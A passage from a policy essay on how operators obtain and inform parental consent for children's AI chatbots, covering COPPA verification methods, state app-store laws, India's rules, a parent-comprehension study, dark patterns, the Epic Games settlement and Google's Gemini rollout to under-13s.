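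There is a decent case against requiring the stronger methods for every children's chatbot. A better identity check doesn't make a chatbot's replies safer, and it shuts out parents without cards or documents. It also gives children more reason to enter a false birth year, since a child who enters the real one has to get a parent to find a passport. Text-plus seems reasonable for a fractions tutor that keeps no memory between sessions. It is much harder to defend for a companion that stores what a child confides, because the company's internal use of that information is what a parent would most want to decide about. A scale based on memory, emotional role-play and length of use would fit these products better than one based on disclosure.

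### The refusal of face estimation in 2024

In 2023, the video-game ratings body ESRB, the age-checking company Yoti and the children's technology firm SuperAwesome asked the FTC to approve facial age estimation as a quick check that didn't require a document (*Application for Approval of a Verifiable Parental Consent Method*). The consenting person would look into a camera, and software would judge whether the face belonged to an adult. Unlike the approved face match, this method would not identify anyone.

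The FTC unanimously denied the application on March 29, 2024, after receiving more than 350 public comments. According to *FTC Denies an Application to Add a New Verifiable Parental Consent Mechanism*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, the agency took "no position on the merits". The denial was therefore not a finding that the technology doesn't work, though people often describe it as one. Yoti had submitted its software for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, and the FTC expected the results to affect its decision. It didn't know when they would arrive and declined to extend its deadline again. The denial was "without prejudice", so the companies could apply again.

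Opponents had objected mostly on privacy grounds. One said in Nextgov/FCW's *FTC rejects software companies’ bid to use facial recognition* (2024) that adults would have to submit their faces for analysis and let companies into the rooms where their children play. The ESRB said it was disappointed that the agency had neither ruled on the substance nor waited. The laboratory published an evaluation of age-estimation software two months later, but the FTC did not include facial age estimation among the methods it wrote into the Rule in 2025.

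Inaccuracy is probably not the best reason to reject face estimation for checking that an adult is consenting. It can't reliably tell a 13-year-old from a 12-year-old, but most parents of young children are at least a decade older than any child COPPA covers, so an operator could set a generous margin and still accept nearly all of them. The margin would be much smaller if the child were 16. Like the approved methods, face estimation would also accept any willing adult, whether or not they are the child's parent.

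### Why most services banned children instead

The FTC estimates that about 6,140 operators may be subject to the COPPA Rule and that at least 94% of them are small businesses. Most large general-audience services, as already described, instead barred children under 13, partly because of the cost of verification. Besides paying a fee for each check, an operator loses every family that abandons the process halfway and takes on the rest of COPPA's duties for each child who gets through.

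A made-up example shows the incentives. Suppose 1,000 ten-year-olds try to join a chatbot service in a month. If the company asks for parental consent, 400 parents start the process, at 50 cents a check, and 250 finish it. The company has spent $200, or 80 cents for each child enrolled, and has lost 750 potential users. A competitor bans under-13s and asks for a date of birth. It turns away all 1,000, but half of them come back and enter a false birth year. The competitor now has 500 child users, twice as many as the first company, and has spent nothing on consent checks. As long as it doesn't learn their real ages, it also has no duties to their parents under COPPA.

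Lowering the fee to zero would change very little. SuperAwesome already runs a free parental consent service, Kids Web Services, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Facial age estimation tech not ready for parental consent primetime, says FTC*. A higher completion rate would change the comparison, as would a rule that stops the competitor from benefiting from false ages.

When Google opened Gemini to younger children in 2025, many of their parents already managed a family account with the company, so it could ask an adult it knew for consent. A new tutoring company has no such accounts and must find each parent itself, which is the main argument for letting someone else do it.

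### Consent at the app store

Apple and Google already hold accounts for most people with a phone, and several US states now want them to do one check that covers every app. In 2025 the FTC considered endorsing consent through such platforms, but it left the Rule unchanged. A group of state attorneys general had told it that parents would have to hand over identifying details less often, and game companies said that having to consent again to each publisher confused parents. Critics feared that a single approval would hide what individual companies did with the data, and Google worried that it would be liable if other companies failed to comply.

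The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act*, passed in 2025, requires app stores to verify the age category of anyone in the state who creates an account. If the person is under 18, the store must link the account to a parent's or guardian's account and get that adult's consent for each app download and each purchase. Before asking for consent, the store must describe the app's age rating, the reasons for the rating and what happens to personal data. It may not accept blanket permission for several apps. The store passes the age category and the parent's answer to each app's developer.

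A district court blocked the law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. The Fifth Circuit then allowed Texas to enforce it during the appeal (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton*, 2026), and on July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to intervene (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The free-speech case itself continues.

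Utah passed its law first but will apply it later. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) weakened the law.

| | Texas | Utah, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since May 28, 2026, during an appeal | Duties begin May 6, 2027 |
| Who may consent | An adult whose legal authority over the minor the store has verified | A verified adult whom the store reasonably believes to be a parent or guardian |
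| New consent if the app's functions change | Yes, if the change is material | No, unless it also affects data categories, age rating, or first-time purchases or ads |
| Apps already on the phone when purchased | Not covered | Covered in part, at the developer's request |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general and, in some cases, private plaintiffs | Only minors and their parents |

Louisiana's version will take effect on July 1, 2027, and a new Alabama law on January 1, 2027, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

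Texas is the only one of the first three states to require proof of legal authority over the child. Hales (2026), in *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart*, expects this to add friction for minors trying to get online. It also isn't clear how a store would verify that authority. A birth certificate shows who a child's parents were at birth, but not who has custody now, and a grandmother raising a child may have no court order. The law protects a store that follows "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. If the industry settles on checking only that the person consenting is an adult, Texas's requirement could end up close to Utah's in practice. The law also protects an app developer that relied in good faith on what the store reported, so it's quite possible that nobody is liable when a 19-year-old cousin poses as a guardian.

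Utah puts even less pressure on stores. A family can sue a store over specific prohibited acts, such as enforcing its terms against a minor without consent or knowingly misdescribing an app to a parent. But the amended law doesn't let anyone sue a store simply for doing a poor job of checking who the parent was.

These laws do fix a few problems. The parent proves her age once, to a company she already deals with, and the child no longer has to give each new service the parent's contact details. The laws may also weaken companies' incentive to avoid learning children's ages. A chatbot company that receives an "under 13" signal from an app store will find it hard to argue that it lacked actual knowledge, and Wiley advises developers in its alert to consider whether such signals trigger COPPA. The company might then have to ask the same parent for consent again, since the FTC has not said that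 consent obtained by a store satisfies the federal Rule.

The Texas and Utah laws cover only some of the ways children use AI products. They apply to apps for phones and tablets, but a child can open most chatbots in a web browser on a laptop, including a school laptop. They don't cover a talking toy unless it comes with an app. A child who borrows her mother's tablet is using an adult's account. Texas requires stores to verify age when someone creates an account, so the wording doesn't clearly cover a teenager who has had one for years. Utah also requires stores to verify existing accounts within a year of the law's start date, but it generally lets minors keep the apps they already have.

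Permission to download also covers whatever the app can do. Suppose a father approves a general assistant in September because his daughter needs help with algebra, and in January the company adds a voice that plays a best friend. In Texas he would probably get a new request, because the Fifth Circuit defines a material change as one that could influence a parent's decision, although the duty is tied to changes in the app's terms or privacy policy. In Utah he might hear nothing, because in 2026 the legislature removed changes in functionality from its list of changes that require a new request. If the assistant could already play a friend in September, neither state would require a second request when his daughter first asks it to.

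Adults bear some of the burden. CCIA (2026), a trade association that sued to block both laws, objects that everyone who has or wants an app-store account in Utah must go through an age check, whether or not they have children. Its members would have to build the system, so it has an interest in objecting, but its description is accurate. It later dropped the Utah case because the legislature had removed the attorney general's role, which left no state official to sue.

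Requiring parental consent at app stores can also keep teenagers from getting help. Texas exempts certain crisis-line apps run by or with governments, nonprofits or authorized emergency services, so a 15-year-old can download one without a parent's consent. Utah's original law had a similar exemption, but the 2026 amendments removed it.

### India's rule for everyone under 18

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 goes further than any US state law by requiring verifiable parental consent before a company processes the personal data of anyone under 18, on any kind of device. It exempts some uses by schools, clinics and others. Unlike COPPA, it has no exception for general-audience services that lack actual knowledge that a user is a child. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare for the consent requirement.

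The rules mainly require a company to check that the person who claims to be the parent is an identifiable adult. The company can use reliable details of identity and age that it already holds, for instance if the parent is a registered user. Otherwise the parent can supply such details, or a virtual token linked to them, from a body that the government has authorized. DigiLocker, the state-backed service in which Indians store official documents, is the obvious candidate. With a token, the parent could prove that she is an adult without sending a copy of her identity card to each chatbot company.

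That deals with the problem of scattered documents, and because the rules cover browsers and toys as well as apps, they avoid the largest gap in the American store laws. However, they require an identifiable adult but not evidence that the adult is the child's parent. Identifying which users are children also remains a problem. The worked examples in the rules begin with the child or the parent telling the company that the user is a child, but a 14-year-old can claim to be an adult by entering an earlier birth year.

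The age limit makes that lie more tempting. A 17-year-old in India needs a parent's consent for almost any online service that processes her data, from a chemistry tutor to a chatbot she might ask about contraception. If her parents have no digital identity documents, or rely on her to operate the phone, she may well complete the parent's steps herself.

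## Telling the parent what the child will be using

Once an operator has reached someone it accepts as the parent, COPPA requires it to explain what it will do with the child's information. It doesn't have to explain how its product behaves, which is probably what a parent most wants to know about a chatbot.

### What a COPPA notice must contain

When an operator asks for consent, it sends the parent a direct notice, which links to the longer online notice on its website or in its app. According to eCFR's *§ 312.4 Notice*, the government's online text of this part of the COPPA Rule, the direct notice must tell the parent:

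- that the operator got the parent's or child's contact details from the child, if it did;
- that it needs the parent's consent, and will not collect, use or disclose the child's information without it;
- what information it intends to collect, how it intends to use it, and how it might disclose it;
- which third parties will receive the information, by name or by category, and why;
- that the parent can allow the collection without allowing disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service;
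- how to give consent, and where to find the online notice;
- that it will delete the contact details if the parent doesn't consent within a reasonable time.

The FTC added the items on intended use and third parties in its 2025 amendments, and had to weigh completeness against brevity in writing them. Two advertising industry groups argued that operators shouldn't have to identify third parties at all, because this would lengthen notices without making anyone more accountable. Children's advocates wanted operators to match each piece of data with its purpose. The FTC rejected both requests. It let operators give either the names or the categories of third parties in the direct notice, but required both in the online notice, along with a policy on how long the operator keeps children's data.

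The parent must also be able to accept the product but refuse to have the child's information shared. An operator needs separate consent to disclose that information to a third party unless the disclosure is "integral", meaning necessary to provide what the customer asked for. The FTC specified that disclosures in exchange for payment, for advertising, or to train or develop AI are not integral. The operator may ask for this second consent during sign-up or later, such as when the child first tries a feature that involves sharing. The parent has to agree through a distinct action, and the operator can't shut the child out if the parent refuses. An operator doesn't need this second consent to train its own model on the conversations.

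The online notice must also explain how a parent can have a child's information deleted. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can delete a row in a database, but once it has trained a language model on a child's messages, traces of them may be spread across the model's parameters. If a parent withdraws consent after a year, the company may therefore delete less of the child's information than the notice implied.

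An operator can send a parent a complete COPPA notice without mentioning that its chatbot will act as the child's best friend. Researchers who enroll a child in a medical trial, by contrast, must tell the parent about the trial's foreseeable risks as well as what they will record.

### An experiment with 293 parents

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a privacy policy parents take in. The researchers adapted a learning app called KidsZone, for children aged 3 to 8, and gave it a policy of a little over 1,000 words. They asked 293 US parents with a child of that age to imagine that the child wanted to use the app, and randomly assigned each parent one of six designs of the policy. After going through it, the parents took a six-question multiple-choice quiz, which they needed five right answers to pass, and they couldn't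 look back at the policy. They then decided whether to consent.

Every design included the full text of the policy, and parents had to scroll to the end. Some designs added highlighting or short notes in plain language. Two designs split the policy into six pages and kept parents on each page for at least five seconds. In the slide design, parents saw the full policy first, then seven slides covering the main terms, and had to stay on each slide for at least five seconds. In three of the designs, parents who failed a quiz could review the material and take the same quiz again, but those who failed twice could not consent.

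| Design | Median time on the policy | Passed at first try | Passed at first or second try | Called the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% | No second try | 17.4% |
| Highlighted | 8 seconds | 19.1% | No second try | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, in timed pages | 55 seconds | 30.6% | No second try | 24.5% |
| Highlighted, with notes | 39 seconds | 20.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
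| Highlighted, with notes, in timed pages | 51 seconds | 14.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then slides | 70 seconds, including the slides | 41.7% | 54.2% | 31.2% |

The median parent shown the plain policy spent 10 seconds on a text that takes about four minutes to read, then nearly two minutes on the quiz. Only 17.4% passed, although 81.5% agreed afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms. Highlighting alone barely helped.

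Parents did worst on the question about a clause that sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Across all six designs, 32.4% of parents picked the right answer from four options, not much better than guessing. Of those who got it wrong and retook the quiz, 68.5% got it wrong again. If the app ever harmed a child, that clause might matter more to the family than anything else in the policy.

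In the three designs where consent did not depend on the quiz, 31 of the 32 parents who passed consented (96.9%), as did 107 of the 110 who failed (97.3%). Parents who had passed made up 22.5% of all the parents and 22.5% of those who consented, so a parent's consent was no guide to whether that parent had understood the policy. Asking for consent screened out three parents who had failed and one who had passed.

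Understanding a policy may still affect what parents choose. The KidsZone policy was fairly ordinary, and a parent who understood it might well have found nothing to object to. A better test of consent as a filter would put an alarming term in the policy, such as the sale of voice recordings, and see whether the parents who noticed it refused. The group who passed was also small. A 95% confidence interval for their consent rate extends down to about 84%, so the study could have missed a real difference of ten points or more.

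In one of the other designs, explanations may have affected whether parents consented. Among parents who passed after reading the highlighted policy with notes, 70.8% consented, compared with 100% of those who passed after the slides. The notes may have given some parents reasons to refuse, or the process may have annoyed them. Ma and colleagues did not set out to test this, and the numbers are too small to tell.

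The advantage of the slides is less certain than it appears in the table. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference in first-try pass rates was between the slides and the timed pages with notes, so the slides did not reliably beat the plain text. Parents in the slide group had also seen the main terms twice, so repetition may explain their better scores.

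The study had other limits. The quiz came straight after the policy, so it measured only immediate recall. The choice was hypothetical, and parents might read more or less carefully when a real child is waiting for the tablet. Of the 1,207 people who began, 914 did not finish. Most left near the beginning, but if the slower designs drove away impatient parents, the study understates how burdensome those designs are.

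### Solove's argument and the replies to it

In *Murky Consent* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, and that better notices can't make it real. Short notices leave out the details that determine the risk, and people don't read or understand long ones. Privacy labels modeled on nutrition labels, which others have proposed, also leave out those details. Solove cites an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and a colleague in which simplifying a notice had essentially no effect on what people understood.

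Even someone who read everything would lack the facts needed to judge a single company. Solove would want to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine the data behind its algorithms. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, he still can't decide with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell. In a book excerpt on TeachPrivacy, his company's blog, he adds that AI algorithms in particular are too complicated for an ordinary person to understand.

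Finally, he argues that people can't keep up with privacy notices and consent requests. Researchers estimated in 2008 that reading the notices would take a person about 201 hours a year, and notices have grown since. Stricter consent rules produce more requests, and people click yes just to dismiss them.

Solove would keep consent, because people should have some freedom to make choices about their data, but his "murky consent" would give a company only a limited license. The company would still have to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests ahead of its own, and avoid unreasonable risks. A parent's consent would let a chatbot company start using a child's data, but wouldn't excuse much of what the company did afterwards.

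Stacy-Ann Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, agrees with much of this but thinks contract law offers useful tests. When courts decide whether an online contract binds a customer, they ask whether the terms were reasonably conspicuous and whether the customer clearly agreed. Some judges now look closely at the screen the customer saw, and one court refused to presume that a person who clicks a box knows what a link leads to. Solove would reserve stronger forms of consent for higher risks, but Elvy wants consent to be meaningful at every level. Her tests would catch hidden terms, but the plain KidsZone policy might well pass them because every parent had to scroll through it before choosing. About five in six of those parents still failed the quiz.

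In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026), Frischmann and Rajtmajer, who both worked on the experiment, propose a stricter test called "demonstrably informed consent". The company that writes the terms would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the important ones. Frischmann and Vardi had already argued that contract and privacy law should adopt this standard. In response to the objection about cost, Frischmann and Rajtmajer note that companies already quiz their own staff in online training courses.

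The experiment gives this idea only partial support. In the three designs with a second try, 67 of 151 parents eventually passed. A real operator with the same rule would have turned away the other 84, or 56%, nearly all of whom would probably have consented. Many of their children would still want the app, and could get into a competitor's by giving a false birth year. The rule might also turn away less educated parents more often. On the first try, 11.8% of parents with a high school education passed, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree, although the study was too small to support a firm conclusion about that gap. The operator would also choose the questions, and could pick easy ones.

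Solove's argument about scale seems weaker for a child's chatbot than for the web in general, because a parent who can't read a thousand privacy policies could still spend five minutes on one product that a nine-year-old will talk to every day. His argument about missing facts is stronger for chatbots, because even the company lacks many of those facts.

### What an operator can disclose about a chatbot

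A company can't list in advance what its chatbot will say to a child, because the chatbot composes a new reply each time. The reply depends on the child's words, the conversation so far and, if the product has a memory, what the child told it last month. Two sisters using the same app can get very different treatment, whereas a toy maker can tell parents how many small parts a toy has and be right about every toy in the batch. The company may also replace the chatbot's underlying model after the parent has agreed.

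On a help page for parents of children under 13, Google warns that Gemini can present false information as fact, that its filters are imperfect and that its replies can seem "overly encouraging or supportive". Google advises parents to explain to the child that Gemini isn't a friend or a place for personal problems and secrets. It also describes extra filters for minors, which are meant to stop Gemini from claiming human emotions or role-playing as a harmful character.

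These warnings are more useful than most privacy notices, but a parent can't learn from them how often any of this happens. They also leave much of the work to the parent, who has to talk the child out of confiding in AI, which many children under 13 already do.

Google's launch of Gemini for children also led to a dispute over what counts as notice. In spring 2025, Google emailed parents who managed a child's account, asking them to remind the child that Gemini "can't think for itself or feel emotions" (9to5Google, 2025). EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay objected in draft letters to Google and the FTC that the email offered parents only a way to opt out (*Suspending Gemini Rollout Due to the AI Chatbot's Unaddressed, Significant Risks*, 2025). They argued that adding a chatbot was a "material change" to what parents had agreed to, so Google needed fresh consent first. Google's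 help page now tells parents that they must turn access on before a child can use Gemini.

The groups' legal argument is plausible because a chatbot collects a new kind of information. But the Rule requires a new notice only for material changes in how an operator collects, uses or discloses data. If an operator made its chatbot's personality warmer without changing its data practices, COPPA wouldn't require it to tell parents. Family accounts don't necessarily solve this problem. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* warns that a child can install an update to an approved app without new approval, even if the update adds content or asks for more data. State laws such as Texas's may require more.

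An operator can still disclose a good deal. It knows whether the chatbot has a memory, whether it has set the chatbot to refuse romantic role-play, and whether staff read any conversations. It can also test the chatbot and publish the results, with the date and the version. If testers posing as children found an unsafe reply in four of 2,000 conversations, the rate would be 0.2%. At that rate, a child who has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would get about one unsafe reply a year. A parent can use that yearly figure much more easily than the percentage, which sounds negligible.

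The average also doesn't show how much exposure to unsafe replies varies between children. A child who asks only about fractions may never see an unsafe reply, while one who confides in the chatbot every night may see several. Results should therefore be reported separately for homework and personal conversations.

Even if the testers found no unsafe replies in 2,000 conversations, the true rate of unsafe conversations could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 100,000 children who each have 520 conversations a year would have about 78,000 unsafe conversations a year.

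### A notice that would be true and useful

Here is a sketch for Pico, an imaginary homework chatbot for children aged 8 to 12. The test results are invented.

> Your daughter wants to use Pico, an AI program that helps with homework and will chat about other things. She gave us your email address. We won't collect anything more from her unless you agree, and we'll delete your address if you haven't agreed within 14 days. If you agree, we'll collect her first name, her age and everything she types. Pico remembers all of this, including what she says about your family, for 90 days and uses it in later conversations. She can still use Pico if you turn the memory off. Pico will talk about friends and feelings if she brings them up. We have set it not to play a boyfriend or girlfriend. It isn't a counselor, and nobody here reads the conversations as they happen. Pico makes mistakes. In March,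 testers posing as children held 1,000 homework conversations and 1,000 personal ones with it. Our reviewers found a reply that was unsafe for a child in one of the homework conversations and three of the personal ones. A child who has ten personal conversations a week might get one or two such replies a year. We haven't tested what happens when a child confides in Pico for months. We use conversations to improve Pico. We would also like to give them to Northgate, another AI company, to train its models, but she can still use Pico if you say no to that. We'll ask you again if anything in this message stops being true. You can answer through the link, where we'll check a payment card without charging it and where you'll find our full privacy notice.

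The parts about data cover what COPPA requires. The parts about Pico's behavior go further, and they are specific enough for a parent to check. A parent who finds Pico playing a boyfriend can show that the company broke its promise, which would be impossible if the company had warned only that its filters "aren't perfect." The Rule forbids "unrelated" material in a notice, and a cautious lawyer might worry that this includes test results. The FTC could settle the question with a sentence of guidance. Until it does, an operator could send the parts about data and behavior as separate messages.

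The sketch takes more than a minute to read, but the median parent spent ten seconds on the plain KidsZone policy. Pico's maker could split the sketch into slides and then ask two questions, one about the memory and one about Northgate. If a parent got one wrong, the screen could show the right answer and ask again. This would be weaker evidence of understanding than a strict pass mark, but it would correct the mistake without turning away half the families.

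Updates are harder to handle. If a company wrote to parents about every new version, they would soon learn to ignore its messages, so in the sketch the company promises a new request only when a statement in the notice stops being true. To know when that happens, the company would have to repeat its tests on each version. Even then, a new version might flatter children far more than the old one while every statement in the notice stayed true.

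## Keeping the parent's choice free of pressure and trickery

A parent can understand a chatbot well and still agree to it only because the screen made it hard to refuse or the child kept asking. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. In a consent system, it can target the parent at the moment of decision or the child, who then pressures the parent.

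### Steering the parent, or the child

Suppose a father is setting up Juno, a hypothetical companion app, for his nine-year-old daughter. The setup screen has switches for memory, voice recording and evening reminders, all on by default. He is in a hurry and presses "Continue", agreeing to all three without deciding about any of them. He wants only the homework help, but the same button also turns on role-play. The button is large and green, while refusing requires him to follow a gray link called "More options" to a second screen.

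If he finds the link and refuses, Juno can keep asking until he agrees. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting a yes, weekly prompts have a 93% chance of getting one within a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), and monthly prompts have a 46% chance. Real parents may become more resistant after the third request, or they may give in sooner than this, but either way the company gains by asking again.

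Juno could also pressure the father through his daughter. If he turned its memory off, Juno could tell her that it would love to remember her birthday but her dad hasn't allowed it. He would then have to deal with an upset child. A reviewer who looked only at the consent screen would miss this.

### What studies of manipulative design have found

Children's apps used characters this way before they had language models. In 2022, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky and colleagues published a study of manipulative design in apps used by young children. About four in five of the apps had it, according to The Independent's *Four in five apps for children use 'manipulative design' to pressure them*. The methods included false time pressure, advertising and screens that were hard to leave. In the game Dragon Mania Legends, a character told players, "Come back tomorrow to get THIS dragon!" Radesky thought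 children might be especially susceptible to pressure from characters they love.

Research assistants coded the apps, without Radesky's input in the case of Noggin, whose advisory board had once paid her (Michigan Medicine, *Design tricks commonly used to monetize young children's app use*). The study counted designs, so it can't show how many children begged a parent for something or how many parents gave in. The dragon's line was also the same for every player, whereas a chatbot can write a new appeal for each child, using the child's name and whatever the child said yesterday.

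More recent work suggests that the settings companies offer as protection have the same problem. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of how teenagers understand privacy and safety settings, describes an expert evaluation of teen accounts on four social media platforms. For every privacy and safety task the experts tried, at least one of the four platforms used a dark pattern. Managing notifications was especially laborious, and so was deleting an account, which a parent needs to do to withdraw consent. The experts judged screens, however, and did not watch families use them.

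In experiments on adults, the design of a consent request did not always affect what people chose. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021), researchers showed 228 people requests to accept tracking cookies, some with a default, a visual emphasis or an obstacle that favored accepting. Most participants accepted every request, whether or not the design pushed them to. In a second experiment, with 255 people, the researchers reversed the designs to favor privacy, and this time the defaults and obstacles did change what people chose.

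This fits the KidsZone experiment, in which about 97% of parents consented whether or not they had understood the policy. If nearly everyone consents anyway, a dark pattern can prevent few refusals, so removing it may not change the consent rate much. The default matters more, because it determines what happens to people who aren't paying attention. The comparison with cookies is imperfect, since parents may think harder about a chatbot their child will talk to every day than about something as trivial as a cookie.

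In the first experiment, people felt more in control when the researchers made the privacy-friendly option harder to choose, perhaps because the extra clicks felt like exercising a choice. Asking parents whether they felt in control may therefore be a poor way to judge a consent screen, since a company could raise its satisfaction scores by making refusal harder.

### The Epic Games case

The best-known US case on dark patterns and children concerned Fortnite, an online game in which players fight and can talk to one another. In December 2022 its maker, Epic Games, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two sets of FTC charges.

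The first set was about privacy and chat. The Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, alleged that Epic had not complied with COPPA's requirements on parental notice, consent, review and deletion, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $520 Million in Penalties for Fortnite Game Maker*. The complaint also alleged, separately from COPPA, that Epic had acted unfairly by turning on live voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. According to the National Law Review, people had bullied, threatened and sexually harassed children through the game.

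The second set was about money. Epic saved players' payment card details by default, which let children buy virtual items with a parent's card. The FTC also accused the company of tricking players into unwanted purchases, and of locking customers out of content they had already paid for if they disputed a charge (Orrick, *6 Top Takeaways from the FTC's $520 Million Landmark Epic Games Settlements*, 2023).

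Epic paid a $275 million penalty for violating COPPA, then the largest ever for breaking an FTC rule, and $245 million in customer refunds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC hits Epic Games with record $520 million in penalties* (2022). It also had to keep voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers, a change it had already made in September 2022, according to Popular Science's *'Fortnite' owner agrees to $520 million FTC settlement*. Epic had to delete the data it had collected in violation of COPPA unless parents agreed to let the company keep it.

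Each practice has an equivalent in chatbots. A parent who let a child play Fortnite had not necessarily agreed to let strangers talk to her, just as a parent who approves a homework helper has not necessarily approved a chatbot that acts as her friend. Saving the card turned approval of one purchase into permission for later ones. Blocking paid content punished parents who objected, and a chatbot company could do the same by deleting a year of a child's schoolwork when a parent turns off role-play.

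The charge about default chat is probably the most useful precedent, because the FTC brought it under its general power over unfair practices, so it extended to teenagers, whom COPPA doesn't cover. But Epic settled, so no court decided whether the default was unlawful. The harm also came from other people, so a regulator who objected to a chatbot's default memory or personality would have to show that the software itself was likely to cause substantial injury.

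### How Google opened Gemini to children under 13

Parents use Google's Family Link app to set limits on their children's accounts. In late April 2025, Google emailed these parents that their children would soon be able to use its chatbot, Gemini. The email suggested homework help and story-writing, and asked parents to teach their children to double-check answers and keep sensitive information out of the chat. It also mentioned that the parental controls families had set for Google Assistant, an older voice assistant, would not apply to Gemini (Li, 2025, *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link*).

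Children could start using Gemini on their own, and Google would then email the parent, who could turn it off (The Record, *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot may violate FTC privacy rules*). A parent who did nothing had, in effect, agreed. The rollout began in the United States in May and went worldwide. It was still automatic when it reached New Zealand in June, according to RNZ's *Google rolls out its Gemini chatbot to Kiwi kids* (2025).

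Some parents were delighted. In *My son is going to be so excited*, Payne (2025) wrote that he would enable it as soon as possible for his 10-year-old, who was "beyond excited". But his son would have had the same access if Payne had never opened the email, so Google couldn't tell a parent who approved from one who hadn't noticed.

An example shows how much the default matters. Suppose 1,000 parents get such an email and 600 read it. Of these, 450 like the idea and 150 don't, but only 100 of the 150 get around to turning the chatbot off.

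| | Access unless the parent refuses | No access until the parent agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Children with access | 900 | 300, if 150 willing parents never get around to it |
| Children with access against a parent's wishes | 50 | 0 |
| Children with access whose parents never decided | 400 | 0 |
| Children without access whose parents would allow it | 0 among parents who read the email | 150 among parents who read the email |

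Neither default matches what every parent wants, but the mistakes in the right-hand column are easier to correct. A child who can't get in will complain, and a willing parent can fix that in a minute. In the left-hand column, 450 children are using a chatbot without a parent's approval and have no reason to mention it. Google's email at first use would have alerted some of their parents, but only after the child had started, and it went to the same inbox as the message many parents had missed.

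On May 21, 2025, EPIC and Fairplay asked the FTC to investigate. Their *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025) argued that Gemini was a material change needing new consent, as already described, and objected that the advice in the email shifted Google's responsibility for safety onto parents. In an accompanying letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they called it "developmentally inappropriate" to expect young children to check a chatbot's answers. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Sherry Turkle were among the signatories.

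Google declined to comment to The Record. It had earlier told reporters that Gemini had strict safety guidelines for children, that it would not train its models on their conversations, and that parents would get an email when a child first used the chatbot, according to heise online's *Google makes Gemini chatbot accessible for children under 13*. In those statements, Google addressed safety and data use but did not explain why a parent's silence should count as permission.

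Google could answer that these parents had already given permission for the whole account. Its current disclosure for parents describes a single account that gives a child access to search, email, shopping, fitness tracking and "other generative AI features", including services not designed for children. This is bundling, because a mother who wants her son to have an email address is also agreeing to a range of services that Google can extend later. Family Link had largely solved the problem of reaching parents, so Google could easily have asked each one a yes-or-no question.

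Google now requires a parent's consent, but the choice remains fairly crude. *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026) described it as "all or nothing" as of November 2026, though Google appeared to be developing daily time limits. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that parents couldn't turn off voice input, so parents who allowed typed questions had to allow spoken ones too.

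Google had been emailing children who were about to turn 13 to tell them they could soon remove Family Link's parental supervision. Critics said the emails presented this as a kind of graduation and undermined parents (Bitdefender, *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash*). Google then announced that any supervised minor would need a parent's approval to turn supervision off (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Google Reverses Policy On Emailing Kids How To Remove Parental Controls*). Google gains from looser controls, so it is poorly placed to argue for them to a 12-year-old, even though there is a reasonable case for giving teenagers more independence as they grow up.

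### Pressure that remains when the screen is fair

Even with a neutral consent screen, some parents won't feel free to refuse. A teacher may set homework that assumes every child has the tool. A mother who refuses an AI tutor at home, while the rest of the class uses it for the same assignment, may reasonably fear that her daughter will fall behind. Schoolwork was the most common reason parents gave in 2011 for letting a child join a service under age. Google's default settings for Gemini in its Classroom software didn't leave the decision to parents. In August 2026 Google switched Gemini on for students under 18 in districts that had already given them access to its AI products (Education Week, 2026). In November it said it would keep Gemini off until administrators turned it on, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026).

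Other parents' choices can also make it harder to refuse. A parent can easily say no when three children in a class of 25 have an AI companion, but when 20 have one and talk about their characters at lunch, refusing leaves a child out. Every parent in the class might prefer that none of the children had one, yet each might say yes to keep their own child from being left out. A better consent screen can't fix this, because each parent still decides separately, but an agreement among the parents of a class might.

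A parent's choice is hardest to keep free of pressure when the child is already attached to a character. A father who is asked for consent after three months, rather than on the first day, may approve data practices he dislikes because refusing would take away something his daughter regards as a friend. Requests can easily come this late, because a child who gave a false birth year may have been talking to the character for months before the company finds out. Some companion apps add to the pressure by discouraging users from leaving.

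An operator can reduce this pressure by asking the parent before the child meets the character. If it learns a child's age late, it can provide a plain assistant while it waits for the parent's answer. It could also offer a version without memory or role-play, so that parents have an option between full access and none. The decision would still be painful for a family whose child is already grieving.

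A lack of money also limits a parent's choice. A parent who can't afford a human tutor may accept a free chatbot on terms that a richer family would refuse. The operator hasn't tricked anyone, and banning the chatbot would leave that family with less help. But the parent's consent is weak evidence that she finds the terms acceptable, which is a reason to judge the terms separately.

### Tests a reviewer can apply

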